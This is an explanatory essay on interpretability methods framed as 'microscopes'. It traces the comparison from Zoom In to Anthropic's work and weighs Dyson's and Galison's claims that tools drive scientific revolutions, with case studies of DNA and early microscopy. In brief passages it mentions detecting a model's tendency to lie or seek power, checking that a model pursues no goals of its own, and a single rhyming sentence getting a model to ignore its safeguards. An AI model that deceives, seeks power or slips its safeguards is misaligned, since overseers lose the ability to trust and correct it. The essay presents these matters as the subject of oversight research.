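# Interpretability methods as microscopes, and the claim that tools drive scientific revolutions

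## What researchers mean when they call interpretability a microscope

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers measure the numbers inside a network and try to work out what those numbers do. Many of them call their methods microscopes. Microscopes let biologists see cells, and cell biology followed. The comparison implies that a good enough instrument for looking into neural networks should also start a new science. The physicist Freeman Dyson made the broader claim, which he linked to the historian Peter Galison, that new tools start more scientific revolutions than new concepts do.

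### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input list holds the color values of the pixels, and the output list holds a score for each category, such as "beagle" or "fire truck". The calculation runs in layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2, so it outputs 0. A neuron's output is called its activation. Researchers also use this word for any number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing one input.

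A program sets the weights during training. It starts with random values and adjusts them many times, each time by a small amount that improves the output on example data. Chris Olah worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he points out that people cannot write a program that translates text very accurately, yet they can train a network that does. He does interpretability research because he wants to know how the network does it.

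A language model applies this kind of arithmetic to text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design. The model takes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. Other layers, which contain the neurons, process the information within each position, so a prompt of twenty tokens produces twenty activations per neuron. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

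Because all of this happens on a computer, a researcher can save any of these numbers exactly. Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists this as an advantage over neuroscience. A neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of cells, with limited choice of which ones, and can present only so many stimuli. An interpretability researcher can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs. The weights, which give the strength of every connection, are stored in a file.

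Even so, the complete record explains very little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people who look inside these systems see matrices of billions of numbers, and that it isn't obvious how those numbers work. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program. A processor can run such a program, but the names and comments that would explain it to a reader are gone, so somebody has to reverse engineer it. Neuroscientists ran into a related problem with brains. They found that individual neurons' responses to a particular input often aren't enough to explain a computation, according to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

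The comparison with a microscope is somewhat imperfect, because a microscope reveals things too small for the eye to see, whereas researchers can already read every number in a network. They lack a way to divide those numbers into meaningful parts, so their methods have to interpret the numbers more than make them visible.

### Features, and why neurons mix them

Most researchers hope to find parts called features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) identifies features with directions in the space of activations. This space has one dimension for each neuron in a layer, and the layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in it. With two neurons, for example, the space is a plane. The further the point lies in a feature's direction, the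 more strongly the network represents that feature. If every feature's direction ran along an axis, each neuron would stand for one feature, and researchers could label the neurons one at a time.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in an image classifier that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Amodei recalls that the vast majority of neurons in language models turned out to be a jumble of different words and concepts. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which researchers can't consider separately.

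The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A hypothetical network with two neurons and three features shows how this could work.

| What the text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Tax law | 0 | 1 |
| Baseball | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| French at strength 0.6 with tax law at strength 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

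Both neurons are polysemantic, since neuron 1 responds to French and baseball, and neuron 2 to tax law and baseball. A later neuron can still pick out baseball. It multiplies the two activations by 0.6 and 0.8, the coordinates of the baseball arrow, and adds the products. When each topic appears alone, baseball scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, French scores 0.6 and tax law scores 0.8. If the later neuron then subtracts 0.8 and replaces any negative result with zero, its output is 0.2 for baseball and zero for the other two.

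As the last row of the table shows, a French text about tax law can produce exactly the same activations as a text about baseball, because the activations of two neurons are not enough to determine the values of three features. The scheme works only as long as the features seldom occur together. Features can overlap much less in a large layer than in a network of two neurons because, as Olah and colleagues note, a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

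They also found a case that looks like superposition. One layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains a neuron that detects cars. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They concluded that the mixing did not result from a failure to tell cars from dogs, because the earlier layer already had a separate car neuron. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Lindsey and colleagues write only that researchers think it partly explains polysemantic neurons.

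### How the comparison developed

*Zoom In*, published in March 2020 by Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI, sets out the argument behind the microscope comparison. It opens with moments when science "zoomed in", such as when microscopes revealed cells and led to cell biology, or when X-ray crystallography helped reveal DNA and led to molecular biology. The authors stress that these changes brought more than precision, since cell biologists study different objects from zoologists and ask different questions about them. They then ask whether deep learning has reached a similar, if more modest, point. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behavior, but they proposed spending thousands of hours on individual neurons and weights instead.

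As a piece of historical reasoning this has an obvious weakness. All the examples are successes, and a list of successes cannot tell anyone how often a new way of looking leads to a new field. The authors are candid about how speculative the rest is, though, and they take their model from a scientist who was partly wrong. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. He held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two and threw out the last. *Zoom In* offers three claims about networks in the same spirit:

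- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network that researchers can study as algorithms.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The authors present detailed case studies of features and circuits from InceptionV1, but they admit that their evidence for universality, the recurrence of features across models, is anecdotal. It consists of a couple of simple visual features found in several image classifiers. Yet a great deal depends on universality. The authors point out that if every species had cells with entirely different contents, it might make little sense to study cells in general. Similarly, if every network had its own features, interpretability would be reduced to studying a few important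 models, and researchers would have to hope that those models stopped changing every year.

Olah and colleagues also describe interpretability as pre-paradigmatic, a term they take from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field don't agree on what they are studying, which methods to use or how to judge results. Olah and colleagues suggest falsifiability as a standard. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They close with the early microscope, which they say languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings. To colleagues who worry that their work is too qualitative to count as science, they point out that the discovery of cells was qualitative too. Anthropic's interpretability team returned to the subject in March 2024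 with "Reflections on Qualitative Research", a note in its online series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

OpenAI used the word as a product name in April 2020, when it released Microscope, a website with pictures of what activates each significant neuron in eight image models (InfoQ, 2020). OpenAI called these models "model organisms", after the few species that biologists concentrate on. The site cut the time to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds. It also gave every neuron a link, so readers could check a claim about, for example, a car detector.

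Five years later, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) applied the comparison to language models. It announced a kind of "AI microscope" and called what it revealed "AI biology". The accompanying technical paper repeats the historical argument that new tools often drive progress in biology, but it hedges more than *Zoom In* did. Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking the comparison between features and cells too literally, because cells are well defined and the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They still call the field pre-paradigmatic and propose judging their method, like a microscope, by the discoveries it makes possible.

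In April 2025 Amodei compared the interpretability he wants to a precise MRI scanner. This "brain scan" would have a high probability of catching a model's tendency to lie or to seek power, and developers could repeat it after each attempt to fix the model, as a doctor rescans a patient after treatment. He bet strongly that this would be possible within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems". This is a much higher standard than a microscope has to meet. Hooke could publish a drawing of a cell without knowing what cells were for, but a radiologist has to be right about the patient, and relies on anatomy that other people worked out long before. An MRI for AI would likewise depend on much of the science that the microscope is supposed to start.

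The older image has spread regardless. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a set of free interpretability tools for the company's Gemma 3 language models. The company says it "acts as a microscope" for the models, and on the download page it compares the tools to the ones biologists use to study individual cells.

### Microscope AI

The similar phrase "microscope AI" refers to using the network as the microscope to study the world that produced its training data, rather than putting the network under the microscope. The idea goes back at least to January 2015, when Olah explained it in *Visualizing Representations* by comparing the network to a telescope. Olah wrote that we can learn about a telescope by observing how it magnifies the sky, but the remarkable thing is what we learn about the stars.

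Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the plan in two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). First, developers train a model to predict a dataset and use interpretability tools to check that the model isn't pursuing goals of its own (in his terms, that it performs no optimization). They then use the same tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and people use that knowledge to make decisions. The plan is attractive for safety because nobody has to build a powerful system that makes the decisions itself.

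So far the examples are small. Olah and colleagues mention neurons that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area. This is a useful cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background, and they hadn't anticipated it. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar opportunity in models trained on biological data, which may have to develop some understanding of biology to predict that data well.

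### Three claims inside the comparison

When researchers call interpretability a microscope in the usual sense, they may be making any of three claims. The most basic is that the methods let us see what is there. This claim needs an argument, because many of the instruments are themselves trained networks. Google DeepMind trained more than a trillion parameters in total to build Gemma Scope 2, which is for a family of models whose largest member has 27 billion. Such instruments can produce artifacts, which come from the tool or the preparation rather than the object. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the mechanisms its own microscope shows may not reflect what goes on in the underlying model.

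Another claim is that researchers can observe a model before they have a theory to explain it. Surprising results support this claim. Anthropic reports that its researchers set out to show that a model writing rhymed verse did not plan ahead, and found that it did. But a tool that searches for directions already assumes a theory of what features are. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* argues that general laws are more likely than finer microscopy to answer the deepest questions, much as thermodynamics reduced the behavior of a gas's many molecules to a few quantities such as pressure and temperature. A commenter objected that safety failures are often narrow, and that a quantity averaged over millions of parameters will miss a failure such as one rhyming sentence getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

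The boldest of the three claims is that interpretability will lead to a new science. That would require accurate findings that carry over from one model to the next, and agreement among researchers on what would count against a finding. Interpretability could produce accurate findings without meeting the other requirements, leaving a large collection of true observations about models that nobody uses any more. The case studies test all three claims by comparing individual methods with the physical instruments that work most like them.

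## Dyson's and Galison's claims about tools and revolutions

The hope that a microscope for neural networks will start a new science depends on the historical view that instruments come first and theories follow. Freeman Dyson quantified this view in *Imagined Worlds* (1997). He counted seven concept-driven revolutions in the previous five hundred years: quantum mechanics and six others that he associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. He also counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions in the same period, which he thought were less impressive to the public but equally important to science.

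### Dyson's count

Dyson gave the same figures in a talk about the mathematician George Green, which Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* reproduces. He said there that the effect of a concept-driven revolution is "to explain old things in new ways", and that of a tool-driven one is "to discover new things that have to be explained". Of the twenty tool-driven revolutions, he named only the one that Galileo began by turning a telescope on the sky and what he called the Crick–Watson revolution, which he credited to the use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of large biological molecules. He said he would not attempt a complete list, so nobody can check the other eighteen.

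Dyson stated the thesis at different strengths over the years. MacTutor's *Freeman Dyson* quotes a line of his from 1996: "The great advances in science usually result from new tools." In *The Sun, the Genome, and the Internet* (1999), he gave philosophy and skilled crafts equal parts in the origin of science, with philosophy supplying the concepts and crafts the tools, according to a passage that The Marginalian (2012) reprints. He returned to the subject in the journal *Science* with *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (2012). Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist who sympathizes with him, summarized that essay in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* as claiming that tools drive revolutions as much as ideas do, or even more. Few people would deny that tools matter as much as ideas, but the claim that they matter more needs the count to support it.

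In a passage that the blog post *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) reproduces, Dyson writes that science needs new concepts as well as new tools. He compares Peter Galison, as the historian of tools, with Thomas Kuhn, as the historian of concepts. He says that "both pictures are true and neither is complete", and that the two men differ largely in emphasis. He finds Galison's view more congenial, although most of his fellow theorists lean towards Kuhn's.

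### What depends on the counting

Counting revolutions requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the planets circle the Sun. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon, which would be impossible in Ptolemy's Earth-centered system. Dyson counts these as two revolutions, the first driven by a concept and the second by a tool. A historian who treated the move to a Sun-centered astronomy as a single revolution would have to classify it as one or the other.

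The total also depends on how large a change has to be. Jogalekar's article lists four concept-driven revolutions in chemistry alone:

- the work of Lavoisier, Priestley and others in sorting substances into elements, compounds and mixtures
- Wöhler's synthesis of urea in 1828, which put substances from living things in the same realm as all others
- Mendeleev's periodic table
- the use of quantum mechanics to explain the chemical bond

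Dyson might include the last of these under quantum mechanics, but the other three would raise his count of concept-driven revolutions from seven to ten. Thermodynamics, which Jogalekar counts among the great revolutions in physics, would make eleven. The share of tool-driven revolutions would then fall from 74% to 65%. Counting more generously would presumably add tool-driven revolutions too, so the true share could be higher or lower than Dyson's.

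Even a well-documented episode can be classed as either tool-driven or concept-driven. *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* (Galison, 1988) describes how two philosophers told the story of the hydrogen atom. In Carl Hempel's account, Ångström measured the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, Balmer found a formula that fitted them, and Bohr explained the formula with early quantum theory. Imre Lakatos replied that science would hardly have slowed down without Balmer, because theorists would have derived his results anyway. In Hempel's account, quantum mechanics owes a great deal to the spectroscope, yet Dyson lists it as a concept-driven revolution.

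Relativity raises the same difficulty. Jogalekar (2010), in *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, recalls Galison's argument that clocks were crucial to Einstein's thinking. Einstein worked in Bern, then a center of clock design, when railway stations had to keep their clocks synchronized. His theory depends on what it means for two distant clocks to agree.

Dyson's count, like the examples in *Zoom In*, is a weak guide to what a new tool will do because it includes only successes. If scientists had introduced 2,000 new kinds of instrument in five hundred years, for example, and twenty had led to revolutions, a new instrument would have had only a one in a hundred chance of starting one, even though most revolutions began with a tool.

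### Kuhn as the target

Dyson and Galison both argued against Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's account, scientists spend most of their time on normal science, solving puzzles within a framework they all accept. Puzzles that resist solution can build up into a crisis. A revolution then replaces the framework, and normal science resumes. Dyson complained that Kuhn had generalized from one case, the quantum revolution of the 1920s, and had written so well that a generation of students came to believe all revolutions start with concepts.

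Kuhn's own early work was more practical than this suggests. Galison's *Practice All the Way Down* describes Kuhn's work on radar countermeasures during the Second World War. Kuhn calculated how much power a jammer would need to hide an Allied ship from enemy radar, using a formula in which some of the key quantities could be off by a factor of ten. In August 1944 he searched abandoned German sites in France room by room, noting the make and frequency of the equipment. After the war he wrote a physics thesis that improved an approximation used to calculate the properties of metals. For lithium, the improvement changed one calculated radius from 2.87 to 2.84 atomic units.

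Galison concludes that everything around Kuhn was what Kuhn would later call normal science, not the upheaval he wrote about. Kuhn's picture of how physics works ran "from theory down, not observation up". His teaching also emphasized theory. A former assistant recalls in *Thomas Kuhn* that when they met to discuss old physics, Kuhn stressed the problems of the time and their links to mathematical and theoretical structures, and said little about experiments.

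Dyson's criticism is still somewhat unfair, because Kuhn's book has a chapter on unexpected discoveries. One of them is Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895, when a screen glowed that should have stayed dark. Kuhn argued that scientists notice such a surprise only because they already know what ought to happen. If he was right, people can discover new things with a tool only if they have definite expectations, which come from concepts.

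### What Galison argues

Galison's main work on the subject is *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of the detectors that physicists use to study subatomic particles. *What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999) outlines the book for a symposium in which five reviewers respond to it. Galison sorts the detectors into two traditions.

The image tradition began with the cloud chamber. When moist air in the chamber suddenly expands, it cools, and droplets form along the path of any charged particle. A photograph of the droplets gives a detailed picture of one event. Physicists in this tradition hoped for a "golden event", a single picture clear enough to establish that something exists. Carl Anderson's 1932 photograph of a positron, a particle like an electron but with positive charge, is a famous example. Later detectors in this tradition included photographic emulsions and bubble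 chambers.

The logic tradition began with the Geiger–Müller counter, which produces an electrical pulse when a particle passes through it but does not show the particle's path. A single pulse is weak evidence, so physicists in this tradition connected detectors to electronic circuits, counted many events and argued from the statistics. They later used spark chambers and wire chambers.

Each tradition had its own training, techniques and idea of good evidence. Robert Millikan taught Anderson to use the cloud chamber, and Anderson taught Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber. The traditions merged in the last quarter of the twentieth century. The time projection chamber of the 1980s used electronic pulses and computers to build three-dimensional images of many events, so physicists no longer had to choose between good pictures and good statistics.

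Galison's more general claim is that theory, experiment and instruments each have their own periods of continuity and their own breaks, and that these breaks usually happen at different times. A physicist can therefore still trust an existing detector after a theory fails. Galison compares this arrangement to a brick wall, which is stronger because its joints are staggered. His 1988 article contrasts it with two earlier views of how science changes. The logical positivists, philosophers who wanted to ground all knowledge in observation, thought that observations accumulate steadily while theories come and go. Kuhn and other critics treated theory as the foundation instead, and held that when a theory breaks down, the observations that depended on it break down too. Galison rejects both views because each assumes a fixed order of importance.

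In this picture, any layer can lead for a while. Galison's example of experiment leading is the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures where theory had made this seem unlikely. Some of the researchers worked without telling their bosses, and theorists had almost nothing to say about the results at first. His example of theory leading is string theory, which flourished in the 1980s without any clear prospect of an experiment.

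Galison uses the term "trading zone" to explain how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders could have separate traditions and still work together. He bases the term on trade between different peoples, who can agree on an exchange while disagreeing about what the goods mean, and who may develop a simplified common language over time. His main example is the wartime radar laboratory at MIT. The physicists there tried to solve radar problems from fundamental electromagnetic theory, which proved too complicated. The engineers tried methods from telephone and radio design, which failed at microwave frequencies. The two groups gradually combined the physicists' concepts with the engineers' rules for analyzing circuits, and by the end of the war they had a new field, microwave physics.

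In these two texts, Galison neither counts revolutions nor claims that tools drive more of them than concepts do. It is Dyson who compares twenty tool-driven revolutions with seven concept-driven ones, and who portrays Galison as the champion of tools against Kuhn. In 1988 Galison wrote that he did not want to replace the older hierarchies with "a technological determinism", which is roughly what a strong reading of Dyson would do. Galison's account may also leave no revolutions to count, because, as the philosopher Alan Chalmers points out in his symposium review, its staggered layers directly contradict the idea of revolutions in which everything changes at once.

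### Testing the thesis on DNA

Dyson's biological example allows a closer test, because historians know each contribution to the 1953 structure of DNA in detail. In X-ray diffraction, X-rays scatter off the atoms in a sample. The scattered waves reinforce one another in some directions and cancel in others, leaving a pattern of spots on a film. The film records how strong the waves are but not how their peaks line up, so nobody can convert the pattern directly into a picture of the molecule.

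In May 1952 Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling, at King's College London, took an exceptionally clear X-ray photograph of a wet DNA fiber. It shows a cross of dark spots arranged in horizontal lines, with heavy marks at the top and bottom. A crystallographer could work out from such photographs that the molecule repeats every 34 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter) along its length and that its units lie 3.4 ångströms apart, with ten units in each repeat. The photographs also indicated a radius of about 10 ångströms. They did not show individual atoms, or how the four chemical bases that carry genetic information fit together.

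It took a theory to get from the cross to a helix. William Cochran, Francis Crick and Vladimir Vand published one in 1952, and Alexander Stokes at King's had independently reached a similar result. They were working out how the atoms of a helix scatter X-rays, and Crick's group had proteins in mind rather than DNA. For a smooth helix of radius *r*, the strength of the scattering on line *n*, at a distance *R* from the vertical axis of the pattern, is proportional to

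J*ₙ*(2π*rR*)²

where J*ₙ* is a Bessel function, a type of wavy curve. The first peak of this curve comes when 2π*rR* is about 1.8 on line 1, 3.1 on line 2 and 4.2 on line 3. The strongest spots therefore lie further from the axis on each successive line, and together they form the arms of a cross. James Watson knew enough of this theory to recognize a helix when Maurice Wilkins, Franklin's colleague, showed him the photograph in January 1953.

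Crick got another clue from Franklin's measurements of a drier form of DNA, which appeared in a report on research at King's. The measurements gave the crystal's symmetry, which Crick recognized from the protein crystals he was studying. He inferred from it that the molecule's chains run in opposite directions. Here too, the data came from diffraction, but interpreting them depended on prior knowledge.

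The base ratios came from a different instrument. Around 1950 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff reported that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine, and about as much guanine as cytosine. He had separated the bases with paper chromatography, in which different substances travel different distances along a sheet of filter paper, and measured the amount of each by how much ultraviolet light it absorbed. Chargaff did not conclude from the ratios that the bases come in pairs.

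Watson first tried to pair each base with another of the same kind, using textbook diagrams that put some hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared an office with Watson and Crick, told him which forms were correct. On February 28, 1953, Watson moved cardboard cutouts of the corrected bases around on his desk and found that adenine paired with thymine has the same overall shape as guanine paired with cytosine, so either pair could fit inside a regular double helix. The pairing also explained Chargaff's ratios, since every adenine would need a thymine and every guanine a cytosine.

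The last ingredient was model building, which Linus Pauling had used to find a helical structure in proteins. He assembled scale models that obeyed the known lengths and angles of chemical bonds, then compared them with the diffraction data. The method still depended on good data. In 1951 Watson and Crick built a model with three chains and the backbones in the middle, and Franklin saw at once that it did not fit the amount of water in DNA. Pauling, who lacked photographs as good as hers, also published an incorrect three-chain model in early 1953.

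Good data without the right model was not enough to find the structure of DNA either. Franklin had her photograph for the rest of 1952, though she spent much of that time on the drier form. By mid-March 1953 she and Gosling had drafted a paper proposing a helix, probably with two chains, for the wet form, but they had not found the base pairs. She might well have found them with more time, but she would still have needed the chemistry.

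On this evidence, X-ray diffraction was necessary for the discovery but not sufficient. The discovery partly fits both of Dyson's definitions. The 34-ångström repeat was a new fact that needed explaining, as in a tool-driven revolution, but the base pairing also explained an old fact, Chargaff's ratios, in a new way, as in a concept-driven one. Watson and Crick admitted in their paper that the published X-ray data were insufficient for a rigorous test of their structure. Much of the structure's appeal was conceptual, because the pairing suggested how a cell might copy its genes.

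The wider use of diffraction is a better example for Dyson, since he referred to big molecules in general. Max Perutz and John Kendrew, whom Jogalekar credits with pioneering the study of protein structure, worked in the same Cambridge laboratory. When Kendrew published the first model of the protein myoglobin in 1958, he remarked on how complicated it was and how little symmetry it had. Nobody had predicted that shape, or could have predicted it from the theories of the time.

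### Doubts about the division, and the defenders' reply

Some historians and philosophers doubt that anyone can separate tools from concepts. Galison notes that instruments and experiments are not free of theory, and he calls for a history of "the embodiment of theory in hardware". David Gooding, another reviewer in the 1999 symposium, argues that new concepts and new techniques develop together. He cites the mapping of field strengths in the rocks of the ocean floor. Some geophysicists at first rejected the images made from these measurements because they did not look like the original data. The images became crucial evidence only after researchers noticed their symmetry, which sea-floor spreading alone seemed to explain.

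The historian Jeff Hughes raises a different objection in the symposium, that Galison chose instruments we now know to have been important. In 1919 the cloud chamber was one of a "barnload" of objects at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, and it was not clear that it would be so productive. Only eight of the four hundred thousand tracks in Patrick Blackett's 1924 cloud chamber photographs contained evidence of nuclei breaking up, and Hughes argues that the photographs became famous partly because they supported the research program of Ernest Rutherford, who ran the laboratory. He also thinks Galison exaggerates the gap between the image and logic traditions. In 1932 Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini were already using electronic counters to trigger a cloud chamber.

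Hughes's account also makes it harder to say what a tool is, because an instrument that starts a revolution in one laboratory may be useless in another that lacks the right supplies. After James Chadwick announced the neutron in February 1932, physicists who wanted to repeat his work needed polonium, so they wrote to hospitals for old radium therapy tubes to extract it from. Merle Tuve's group in Washington had the circuit diagrams for the Cambridge amplifier but could not obtain one of the electronic valves it needed, and ended up relying on radio amateurs in seaports.

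In his 2012 defense of Dyson in Scientific American, Jogalekar concedes part of this and does not claim that Kuhn was wrong. He argues that complex systems are hard to work out from theory, so sciences that study them have to rely on instruments. Physicists can solve the equations for the simplest molecule and approximate the solutions for larger ones, but chemists learned most of what they know about molecular structure from X-ray diffraction and nuclear magnetic resonance, which probes atoms with magnetic fields. At the time, Jogalekar thought it was still far harder to predict the most stable arrangement of a simple molecule in a crystal than to grow the crystal and examine it.

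Unlike a single total for all of science, this argument explains why tools might lead in some fields and concepts in others. Later events partly support it. Jogalekar expected a conceptual revolution to solve protein folding, the problem of how a protein gets its shape. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately after training on structures that crystallographers and others had measured. This gave biologists a very useful tool but not a general theory of folding.

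Darwin is the obvious counterexample, since he produced one of the greatest concept-driven revolutions in a science about as complex as any. Jogalekar accounts for him by suggesting that the two kinds of advance alternate. After "a few" rounds of discovery with new tools, he writes, a field becomes ready for someone to unite the facts in a theory. Dyson's totals, almost three to one in favor of tools, fit this pattern, although they don't show the order in which the revolutions came. If Jogalekar is right, whether tools or concepts drive more revolutions matters less than which of them a particular field needs next.

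### Four questions for every instrument

Dyson's count cannot show whether a particular instrument will change a science. The DNA case suggests looking at what the instrument contributed and what its users had to add. Four questions help separate the two, and they apply equally to physical instruments and methods for studying neural networks.

- What does it record directly? An X-ray film records the darkness of spots, and a cloud chamber produces a line of droplets. Neither records a molecule or a particle.
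- What assumption turns the record into a picture? Watson could see a helix in Franklin's photograph because a theory predicted what pattern a helix would make. If the assumption is wrong, the picture may be wrong even though the record is accurate.
- How do its users catch an artifact? In the 1920s physicists in Cambridge and Vienna counted fragments of atoms by watching for faint flashes on a screen, and they got conflicting results. In December 1927 Chadwick went to Vienna and had the observers there count without knowing what to expect. The extra flashes disappeared. The dispute made physicists distrust the whole technique, as Hughes notes in the symposium, and they turned to other detectors.
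- What did it find that nobody was looking for? Dyson's definition of a tool-driven revolution requires discoveries that need explaining, and an instrument that only confirms what its users expected hasn't made any. C.T.R. Wilson built his first cloud chamber in 1895 to imitate clouds in the laboratory. It went on to show the tracks of particles that physicists had not yet discovered when he started.

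## Reading single neurons, compared with the light microscope

The most direct way to study a neural network is to pick one neuron and find out what activates it strongly. Olah and colleagues had this kind of work in mind when they compared interpretability to early microscopy. The comparison fits fairly well. A light microscope magnifies the specimen itself, and a researcher reading a neuron likewise works with the network's own activations and weights, without training a second network to interpret them.

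### How to read a neuron

The easiest method is to collect dataset examples. A researcher runs a large set of images through the network and looks at the ones that excite the neuron most strongly. If these all show dogs, the neuron may detect dogs, or it may detect something that often appears with dogs, such as grass or leashes. The researcher can't tell which from the images alone.

Feature visualization gets around this by making an image from scratch. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a program that starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and changes the pixels to raise the activation. It repeats these steps many times. Everything in the final picture is there because it helped to excite the neuron, so the method shows causes and not just associations. The picture still depends on what the program maximizes. When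 the program maximizes the probability that a classifier assigns to a category, it often does so by suppressing the evidence for other categories. Maximizing the category's raw score gives better pictures.

Researchers can also draw synthetic images with known properties and read the weights that connect the neuron to others. They used all of these methods to study a family of InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curves. *Curve detectors* explains that researchers disagreed about whether networks really contain features that people can name, and that these neurons seemed a good way to make progress. Most researchers already accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted the reports of neurons for ears or faces, and curves fell somewhere between these cases.

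Each neuron in the family responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the neurons cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments for this reading. Images optimized to excite the neurons show curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. Photographs that excite them moderately tend to contain imperfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle. Synthetic curves excite a neuron only near its expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

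The other three arguments use the weights. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in an image, so the weights from one neuron to another can be viewed as a small picture, here a five-by-five grid. The positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation lie along a curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one fires at successive points on the same arc. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative and lower the later neuron's activation. Neurons in the next layer that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation, and their version behaved much like the original.

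The handmade version is especially good evidence, because it is hard to build a working copy of something you have misunderstood. But Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some other kind of image might occasionally activate a curve detector, and that they don't know what many of the smaller weights do.

The researchers also found unexpected structure in InceptionV1 by reading its weights. The network has two mirrored sets of neurons for recognizing dogs' heads, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each set lowers the other's activations, and later neurons combine the two to detect a head facing either way. The network could instead have recognized dogs' heads from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

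### What the early microscope could show

*Zoom In* claims that microscopes languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*. The dates roughly fit, since compound microscopes, which use two or more lenses, came into use around 1620 and Hooke's book appeared in 1665, but "languished" is too strong. Francesco Stelluti used a microscope to draw the parts of a bee in 1625. In 1661 Marcello Malpighi reported the capillaries that connect arteries to veins. William Harvey's theory of circulation required these vessels, but nobody had seen them before.

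The longer delay was between Hooke's observation of cells and cell theory. He counted about sixty cells in an eighteenth of an inch of cork, which makes each about 24 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) long. He was looking at the empty walls of dead plant tissue and did not suggest that all living things consist of cells. In the 1670s Antonie van Leeuwenhoek discovered bacteria and other single-celled organisms with tiny lenses he made himself. By the early 1690s Hooke was complaining that hardly anyone but Leeuwenhoek still used the microscope for serious work. Matthias Schleiden did not propose that plants are built from cells until 1838, and Theodor Schwann extended the idea to animals in 1839.

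Poor lenses explain part of the wait. Glass bends blue light more than red, so a simple lens focuses the colors at different distances and puts colored fringes around everything. A compound microscope then magnifies the fringes. Light passing through the edge of a lens also comes to a focus at a different point from light passing through the center. Instrument makers could reduce both errors by blocking the edge of the lens, but this cost them detail. Ernst Abbe showed in 1873 that the smallest separation a microscope can resolve is about

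*d* = *λ* / (2 NA)

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometers, a narrow aperture of 0.1 gives a limit of 2.75 micrometers, which is wider than most bacteria. A good modern lens with an aperture of 1.4 resolves about 0.2 micrometers.

Flawed lenses could also mislead observers. In the 1820s, several anatomists reported that animal tissues consist of tiny globules of about the same size. In 1827, Joseph Jackson Lister, a wine merchant who studied optics, and the physician Thomas Hodgkin examined tissues through a lens that combined different kinds of glass to correct color distortion. They found no such globules. Many of those reported earlier were probably artifacts of the older lenses.

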